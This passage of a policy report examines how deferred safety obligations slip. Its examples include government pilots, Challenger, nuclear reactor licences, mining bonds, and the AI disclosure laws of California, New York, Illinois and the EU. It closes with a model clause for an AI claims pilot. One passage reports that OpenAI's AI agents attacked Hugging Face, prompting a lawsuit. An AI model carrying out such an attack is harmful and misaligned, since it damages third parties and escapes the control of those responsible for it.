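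The threshold is lower if the regulator also makes the firm complete the work. Being caught would then cost 8 million, so the firm would do better to comply once the chance of enforcement passed 37.5%, which is still almost twice the 20% in the example.

Real firms also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, and many of their employees care about the users, so many firms resist the pressure in this example. Drug companies, for instance, finished roughly half of their confirmatory trials on time even though they could sell the drugs in the meantime.

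A gate gives the firm a strong reason to get through it quickly, which tempts it to get the condition relaxed instead of finishing the work. Suppose persuading somebody to relax the condition would take one month. Compared with doing the work, the firm would gain three months of income (6 million) and save the 3 million the work would cost.

The chance of enforcement also tends to fall as the product spreads, because stopping a widely used product hurts its users as well as the firm. If the chance of a 5 million fine is 70% when the product has a thousand users and 20% when it has a million, the expected penalty drops from 3.5 million to 1 million. A firm that expects to miss its deadline then has an incentive to grow as fast as it can beforehand.

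Regulators in this position may have good reason to hesitate, because taking a record system away from a hospital overnight could easily do more harm than the fault in it. Government reforms pose the same difficulty. Civil Service World's *Civil service ‘implements policy without piloting it’* reports that the economist Rachel Glennerster described them as hard to stop or unwind once they are under way.

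### Pilots that report after the decision

Governments often decide to expand before they have results from their pilots, even though they don't earn income from expansion. In *Trying It Out*, Jowell (2003) reviewed pilots of British government policies for the Cabinet Office. His panel identified well over 100 that had finished within the previous five years or were still running, and interviewed civil servants and three ministers. Everyone they interviewed supported piloting in principle, but once ministers had announced a major policy, the momentum behind a national roll-out was sometimes impossible to resist, and the government later had to spend more to correct flaws that a pilot could have revealed.

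The Scottish Executive, for example, piloted drug treatment and testing orders in Glasgow and Fife. Under these orders, people who committed crimes to pay for drugs received treatment and regular drug tests. The Executive began a phased national roll-out in September 2001 on the strength of encouraging interim findings, before the evaluation report appeared in 2002. According to Jowell, political pressure and the earlier roll-out in England and Wales influenced the timing, and some judges still had little experience of the orders when researchers evaluated the pilots.

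Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*, describe a more abrupt case. In 2006, 13 English local authorities began testing individual budgets, which let people who needed social care choose and buy their own services. Researchers randomly assigned people to a budget or the usual services. Less than a year later, a new minister announced that individual budgets would soon become national policy. Local staff then had to prepare for the roll-out while explaining to the comparison group why they couldn't have a budget yet.

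These were social policies, and the missing results were mostly about whether they worked. Announcing an expansion before the results are in is worse when the pilot is supposed to reveal which safeguards a system needs, because the people running it can then add only those they can finish by the announced date.

Even when pilot results arrive on time, they can mislead because officials often choose unusually favourable sites. In the individual budgets pilot, six of the 13 authorities had already tried such budgets on a small scale, and health department officials helped the sites work out how to set each person's budget. In a trial of equipment for monitoring patients at home, two of the three sites had used such technology before. To pilot Earnings Top-Up, a benefit for low-paid workers without children, the government picked areas where it expected the largest effect.

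Starting with experienced staff is sensible when a mistake could hurt somebody. But the results then apply to places with experienced staff and extra help, and an ordinary site may have neither. England's smart motorway programme made the similar mistake of relying on good results from a road where the refuges were much closer together.

Ettelt and colleagues interviewed 31 people about three pilots and concluded that policymakers were using the pilots mainly to promote government policy. The researchers had chosen pilots that had thorough independent evaluations and that officials were comfortable discussing, so the problem may well be worse in pilots that are evaluated less carefully.

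### Promises that lose their owner

A common hazard with deferred work is that the people who agreed to finish it, and know why it matters, may have changed jobs by the time it is due. Their successors inherit a product that appears to be working. The minister who cut short the wait for evidence on individual budgets, for example, had not been in office when the trial began. Earnings Top-Up ended differently but for a similar reason. It had been piloted for several years when a new government came in and preferred other measures.

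Sometimes nobody was ever clearly responsible for the task. An English hospital with no register of its digital tools can't follow up on a missing safety case. California splits responsibility for robotaxis between two agencies, so one can leave a problem to the other.

New personnel can also help. *The PRDC in Court* suggests that new commissioners might have brought a fresh perspective to the decision on the reactor's operating licence, since they had not approved its construction. Someone needs to be responsible for completing a deferred task, but the person who judges whether it is complete should preferably not be the one who allowed the delay.

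People who remember an obligation may still rewrite it as it comes due, as Anthropic did with its promise to define its next safety level. Such changes are hard to judge because, as a deadline approaches, a developer learns both how burdensome the requirement will be and whether it makes sense.

Even small changes of wording can be contentious. In December 1958 the AEC found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor like PRDC's could operate safely at the site. Five months later it repeated the finding but added that this was for the purposes of the provisional construction permit. The appeals judges concluded that the AEC no longer believed its December finding, but the U.S. Supreme Court thought the new phrase merely described the kind of decision the AEC was making. A rewritten obligation deserves more trust if it replaces the old protection with another, or if someone who gains nothing from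 the change has agreed to it.

### Getting used to a fault

Sometimes people stop seeing a fault as serious, without anyone meaning to evade a requirement. The best-known account of this is sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design wasn't meant to allow any damage, but they studied the damage, concluded that the seal had enough margin to be safe, and kept flying. When it happened again, it was already familiar. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

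In 1985, after worse damage, NASA formally barred further launches until it had dealt with the problem. It then waived that restriction for six flights in a row, so launches continued while engineers were still working on a better joint.

Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. Other accounts give more weight to schedule pressure and to managers overruling engineers' objections to launching in the cold. If Vaughan is right, larger fines would do little to address this cause of slippage, because people who believe a fault is harmless don't expect to be penalized for it.

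Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Fermi 1. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that in June 1966 the sodium leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25% hotter than the sodium leaving others. By August the difference was 40 to 47%. Workers suspected faulty sensors, so they moved four fuel elements to see whether the high readings moved with them. This was a reasonable way to check, but it required restarting the reactor, and the fuel melted during that run.

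Most odd readings turn out to be harmless, and an organisation that stopped for every one could not operate. The danger comes from treating the last lucky outcome as evidence that the next odd reading will be harmless too. Before anyone gets used to small deviations, it helps to write down how large a deviation would stop the work.

### The case for deferral

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Brennan's opinion rested on the difficulty of knowing the harm early, and Douglas's dissent on the difficulty of changing the technology later.

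A pilot avoids the dilemma by letting people learn about a technology while it is still small enough to change. That is a good reason to start before every requirement has been met, but it doesn't justify expanding before anybody has looked at the results.

Early requirements can also mandate the wrong safeguard, as a rule requiring guides for melted fuel would have done at Fermi 1. Late in the reactor's design, somebody worried that melted fuel might collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction. The designers added metal guides to spread it out, with zirconium linings to protect the guides from the heat. Two of the linings came loose and caused fuel to melt. Workers later removed the guides after deciding that they served no useful safety purpose.

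But Lochbaum points out that the designers could have avoided the accident by asking what would happen if a lining broke loose. An early rule might not have helped, but more thought at the start would have. When little is known, a regulator can reasonably leave open how a developer must demonstrate safety, while still requiring a satisfactory demonstration before the product goes beyond a certain number of people.

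Some evidence can come only from use, as with the queue of lost orders at the veterans' hospital in Spokane. The need for such evidence justifies deferral when laboratory tests can't answer the question, and only for as much use as the answer requires. It would not have excused the South Wales police from checking their facial recognition software for bias, which could be done in a laboratory. It was also a weak argument in the reactor case because, according to the D.C. Circuit, the AEC expected the missing evidence to come from experiments and from other reactors, including one at Dounreay in Scotland. PRDC didn't need to build its own reactor to get that evidence. The AEC's better argument was that building early would save years.

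Delay also harms people. Early access to cancer drugs has given some patients years of life, and people left out of a long pilot of a useful policy go without its benefits. One minister told Jowell that pilots can seem to give very deprived people "unequal access to benefits". When the government tested payments to encourage teenagers from poor families to stay in education, MPs from neighbouring areas pressed hard for their constituents to get the payments too.

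This argument is strongest when the benefit is large, people have no good alternative, and any harm would show up quickly enough to be reversed. It is also stronger when the people who bear the risk are the ones who stand to gain. A dying patient who tries an unproven drug could benefit from it directly, while someone who lives near a reactor may not benefit from the reactor in the same way. A 1957 AEC study estimated that a major accident at a large reactor could, in bad conditions, kill people up to 15 miles away, although the experts thought such accidents extremely unlikely. The AEC was right to let PRDC risk its own money during construction only if the agency was also prepared to leave the finished reactor idle.

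The case for deferral also depends on how long the delay turns out to be. Suppose a new treatment would save 20 lives a month, and a safety test takes six months. If the treatment's release waits for the test, 120 people die whom it would have saved. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the treatment has a hidden fault that kills 500 people every six months until the test reveals it and the maker fixes it. Releasing the treatment at once would then cause 25 deaths on average during those six months, so deferring the test saves 95 lives on balance.

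Now suppose the firm, no longer losing income, takes three years to finish the test. The fault would kill 3,000 people in that time, which at a 5% chance is 150 deaths on average. Early release still saves 120 lives compared with requiring the firm to finish a six-month test before selling. Deferral now leads to a net loss of 30 lives on average instead of saving 95, although the treatment and the fault are the same.

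## Which mechanisms make deferred obligations stick?

Deferring the test in the last example saved lives only if the firm finished it on time. Anyone who allows a deferral therefore needs a way to make the firm finish. To compare mechanisms, it helps to ask whether each one acts before scale-up, who judges whether the firm has done the work, what the firm loses if it hasn't, and whether there is evidence that the mechanism works.

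| Mechanism | Acts before scale-up? | Who judges? | What does failure cost? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Yes | Usually a regulator | The income from expanding | Good for reactors, mixed elsewhere |
| Automatic expiry | Only if a cap keeps the product small until then | Whoever can renew the permission | The right to continue | Limited, and officials often renew |
| Money held back | No | Whoever holds the money | The sum held | Mixed, because the sum is often too small |
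| Disclosure backed by fines | Rarely | The company, then a prosecutor | A fine | Too new to tell for AI |
| Independent audit | Only if release waits for it | An outside auditor | Whatever follows a bad result | Too new to tell for AI |

### A reactor with 875 conditions

Justice Douglas feared that no agency would turn down a company that had already built its reactor. The combined licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reduces this problem by settling most safety questions in advance. It lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must carry out and the result each must give. Under eCFR's *§ 52.103 Operation under a combined license*, the company may not load fuel or operate the reactor until the NRC finds that these criteria are met. By then the NRC has to decide only whether the company built what it promised, which is a narrower question than whether a finished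 reactor is safe enough.

Vogtle units 3 and 4, in Georgia, were the first reactors to go through the whole process. Their operator, Southern Nuclear, received both licences in February 2012. Each time it completed an item, it sent the NRC a notice explaining how it had done so. NRC staff reviewed every notice and rejected those that simply asserted success. They also planned inspections for about 37% of the items at Unit 3, mainly those where inspection was most likely to reveal a serious flaw, according to NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*. Inspectors spent about 53,500 hours on direct inspection across both reactors, going by the totals in NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*.

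Southern Nuclear declared Unit 3 complete on 29 July 2022 and got permission to load fuel five days later. For Unit 4, a year later, permission took eight days. The whole project ran about seven years late. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the owners had expected the reactors to start in 2016 and 2017 and to cost $14 billion, and the final bill was more than $30 billion. Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024), in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, concluded that the NRC had caused no unnecessary delay. Both work for the NRC, so this is a self-assessment, but the short waits at the end support it.

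The best evidence that the gate was binding comes from the electrical cables. Builders must keep certain cables apart so that one fire or fault can't disable both a safety system and its backup. Southern Nuclear reported about 600 places at Unit 3 where the separation fell short, according to WABE's *Nuclear Regulators Up Scrutiny Of Plant Vogtle, Citing Issues*. The NRC sent a special inspection team in June 2021. Utility Dive reported that the agency would not let the owners load fuel until they had finished the repairs and met the licence conditions. Inspectors closed the matter in March 2022, four months before the company declared the reactor complete.

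The owners had planned to load fuel in November 2020. If they had faced a deadline for fixing the cables instead of a requirement to fix them before startup, they might have started the reactor and done the repairs while it ran.

### How the conditions changed

The number of items in Unit 3's licence fell from 875 to 398. Unit 4's fell from 869 to 364, according to NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4*. Southern Nuclear had asked to merge related items and delete duplicates to reduce paperwork, and the NRC agreed, so the lower totals don't mean that the NRC dropped more than half of its requirements. But the NRC doesn't break down the reductions, so it's unclear from the totals how many conditions became easier to meet.

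The NRC relaxed at least one licence requirement during construction. Southern Nuclear's licence required a gap between two neighbouring buildings, one of which houses safety equipment, so that they would not collide in an earthquake. In 2018 the NRC reduced the minimum gap from four inches to three. Builders then found that a bulge in one wall left only 2 3/16 inches. Southern Nuclear asked for a minimum of 2 1/16 inches in that spot, as NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Intervention Petition and Terminating Proceeding)* (2020) recounts. An environmental group asked for a hearing. NRC staff approved the change on 4 August 2020, six days before a licensing board rejected the group's request.

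This condition counts as "changed". The change may well have been harmless. The three inches were meant to leave at least one inch during the strongest earthquake the plant must withstand, and the company's modelling showed that more than an inch would remain. Relaxing a number is reasonable if someone independent confirms that the new number still serves the original purpose. But the wall was already standing when the NRC had to decide, which is the situation Douglas worried about.

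Outsiders had little chance of influencing the decision to load fuel. In 2020 a campaign group, Nuclear Watch South, argued that Southern Nuclear's notices about concrete structures lacked the detail needed to show that the work would meet the criteria. The commissioners denied the group a hearing in NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2020). To get a hearing, a group must present evidence that the company has missed or will miss a particular criterion and that this would endanger the public. It can't argue that the criterion is too weak. Yet the company has to submit only a summary of its evidence, and it keeps the underlying test reports for NRC inspectors. A group can ask the company for missing information, which Nuclear Watch South had not done, but in practice only the NRC judged whether the criteria were met. Even if the NRC grants a hearing, it can let the reactor run in the meantime if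 it is satisfied that the public is adequately protected.

Some of the criteria were badly written, as Nist and Lopez-Santiago describe:

- A protective coating had to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. One batch came in at 99.88, so the company had to write a report justifying its use and the NRC had to review it.
- Several tests had to take place under "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow, but the licence never defined these. The company and the NRC sometimes disagreed about what they were.
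- Inspectors had to check the covering on certain sensor cables after installation. Workers can install those sensors only after loading fuel, and they couldn't load fuel until the NRC had found every criterion met. The NRC had to amend the licence.

These disputes show that even engineers with years to write a condition can get it wrong, though none of them suggests that gates are a bad idea. There should be a way to correct a condition, and someone other than the company that benefits should decide whether to do so.

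The Vogtle obligations count as "met before scale-up", except for those that changed. That is a better record than most in this report, but it comes from two reactors at one site. Two more in South Carolina began under the same process, and their owner abandoned them in 2017. Reactors also suit this method unusually well. An unfuelled reactor earns nothing, nobody can load fuel by accident, and the design stays much the same for decades, whereas an AI developer may change its product every few weeks.

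A gate also has to come before the expansion it is meant to control. The FDA's rule that a confirmatory trial be under way at approval makes companies start the trial, but lets them sell before they finish it. The FCA's restricted authorisation is better placed, because it limits a firm's customers until the regulator lifts the restriction. A gate is also useless if an organisation can avoid it by renaming the expansion, as the US Air Force did when it kept buying tankers as "low-rate" production.

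### Permission that runs out

A regulator that wants to stop a product normally has to gather evidence, make a decision and perhaps defend it in court. Sales can continue in the meantime, as they did during the long dispute over the drug Makena. If permission expires automatically, the firm must instead apply for renewal and show what it has done, and it loses its right to operate if it delays. Expiry can therefore protect the public even when the regulator is too short of staff or too afraid of a lawsuit to act.

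An expiry date works only if the regulator is willing to let the permission lapse. Ministers found it easier to keep extending Britain's e-scooter trials than to write permanent rules or take the scooters away. Suppose a permission has a 90% chance of being renewed at each renewal date, whether or not the firm has done its safety work. It then has a 59% chance of still being in force after five renewal dates, and a firm that expects this has little reason to hurry.

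Capping the number of renewals helps. Utah's AI agreements originally allowed one extension, and the EU's rule for testing high-risk AI outside a sandbox also allows one. Each renewal could shrink the permission, for example by halving the number of users. The power to renew could also go to someone who did not approve the pilot and would not be embarrassed if it ended.

An exemption's expiry date matters less than how far the product can spread before then. Homeshare, the New Zealand property company, can make only ten offers under its exemption, so few people will depend on it when the exemption expires. Zoox may have thousands of robotaxis on the road when its exemption expires. Letting that exemption lapse would strand passengers and idle an expensive fleet, so the regulator will be under more pressure to renew it.

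### Money held back

Governments often make a mining company post a bond, or another financial guarantee, before it digs. The company gets the money back once it has restored the land. If it goes bankrupt or walks away, the government uses the money to do the work. The bond makes the company bear some of the cost of failure from the beginning, but it can't get the land restored before scale-up because the mining has to happen first.

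The usual weakness is that the bond is too small, and congressional auditors have found such shortfalls at mines on US public land. If restoring a site costs $10 million and the bond is $6 million, a company saves $4 million by abandoning it. A bond that covers the full cost when the mine opens can also become too small. If clean-up costs rise by 3% a year, it will cover only 55% of them after 20 years. Regulators therefore need to recalculate the bond regularly, but a company in financial trouble will find it hardest to top up, and its bond is the one the government is most likely to need.

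A buyer can also release withheld money too soon, as the US Air Force did when it paid Boeing some of the money withheld for tankers that still had critical defects. A government agency could easily withhold payment for AI it buys, since it already controls the contract. Withholding payment does less for people outside the contract, such as a hospital's patients. Keeping part of a supplier's fee protects them from receiving the wrong medicine only if the threat of losing that money makes the supplier more careful.

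### What the AI laws can stop

Three US states have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain amount of computing power. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the day they deploy it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger.

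A developer would now break the law if it published the safety report for any new frontier model weeks after launch, as OpenAI did with Deep Research and Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's argument that its release was only "experimental" would also be harder to make, because letting outsiders use a model counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. That exception is open to some interpretation, but it probably wouldn't cover a model offered to hundreds of millions of people.

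SB 53 also turns a voluntary safety framework into a legal obligation, though only until the company changes it. A company that weakens its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and no official has to approve it, so the law would still have allowed Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. The law may discourage precise promises, since a company that sets a numerical limit can be fined for violating it, while one that promises "appropriate" measures is fairly safe from fines.

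The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each kind of risk. California's law omits "in detail", so vague frameworks may be harder to defend in New York. The RAISE Act also bars large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could meet this requirement and release a model with no safeguards.

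The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Even the smallest company these laws cover takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a $1 million fine is less than its revenue for one day. If breaking its framework let the company launch a week earlier, the fine alone would not deter it, though bad publicity and lawsuits might.

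New York's final law dropped the independent audit requirement that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, includes one. Most of the Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, and large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These audits let an outsider regularly check whether a company follows its own framework, which none of the safety scorecards can do. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its successor less than three months apart, so with yearly audits, a company could release a model to the public and replace it before an auditor looked at either.

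The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that refuses. But developers don't need its approval before releasing a model. Its powers resemble those of California's DMV, which can suspend a driverless car permit quickly but only after the cars are on the road. A recall would also have little effect on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

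None of these laws requires a company to wait for an official to judge its safeguards. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 relied on export controls, which Congress did not design to check AI safety.

Enforcement has barely begun. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's AI agents four months earlier on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A large judgment could make other companies more careful, but it would come too late for the people this attack affected.

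### A model clause for an AI pilot

The details of a condition matter as much as the type of mechanism. Suppose a government office wants to pilot an AI system that recommends whether to approve claims for housing support. A caseworker will make every decision during the pilot. The office hopes to use the system nationally with much lighter checks, but doesn't yet know how often the system would turn away people who qualify.

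In a typical contract, the supplier might agree to "put appropriate safeguards in place before wider roll-out, subject to satisfactory testing". The table shows this clause beside a more specific one.

| Element | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Appropriate safeguards" before "wider roll-out" | The office may use the system on at most 5,000 claims, whatever it calls the expansion, until the system passes the test |
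| Measure | "Testing" | How many eligible people the system would refuse, in a random sample of 1,000 eligible claims that two caseworkers have judged without seeing its advice |
| Threshold | "Satisfactory" | At most 12 wrong refusals, with one retest on new claims |
| Judge | Nobody named | The government's external auditor, who draws the sample and publishes the result |
| Owner | "The supplier" | The office's head of claims, who must hand over the task in writing before leaving |
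| Expiry date | None | 31 December 2027, with one extension of three months that only a minister can grant, giving public reasons |
| Consequence | None | The office switches the system off, caseworkers handle claims without it, and the supplier loses the 20% of its fee that the office held back |

The threshold is 12 because a system that wrongly refused 2% of eligible people would refuse an average of 20 people in a sample of 1,000, and would have only about a 4% chance of refusing 12 or fewer. A pass is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 2%. The clause allows a retest because a system with a true rate of 1% would still fail about one time in five. It allows only one because a bad system would eventually pass by luck. With ten attempts, a system with a true rate of 2% would have about a one in three chance of passing at least once.

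Suppose the system wrongly refuses 30 people in the sample, or 3%. Under the vague version, the manager can call this satisfactory because caseworkers catch most of the mistakes. The office adds three more towns and calls them an extended pilot. The manager then moves to another job, and the successor sees a system that has run for a year without complaints. When the office finally reduces the caseworkers' checks, no one has clearly broken the contract, but the system is handling 200,000 eligible claims a year and recommending refusal for about 6,000 people who qualify.

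Under the specific version, 30 is more than 12, so the limit of 5,000 claims stays. The supplier can improve the system and try once more. If it fails again or runs out of time, the office has to switch the system off, which it can do without much disruption because caseworkers have been deciding every claim all along.

The specific clause could still miss problems that testing doesn't reveal. Veterans' hospitals met their condition about faults found in testing, but the queue of lost orders emerged only when staff used the software on patients. The auditor should be able to add a condition if the pilot reveals a new way for the system to hurt people. The office should also repeat the test after every major update, because a pass in 2027 is weak evidence about a model that the supplier installs in 2028.
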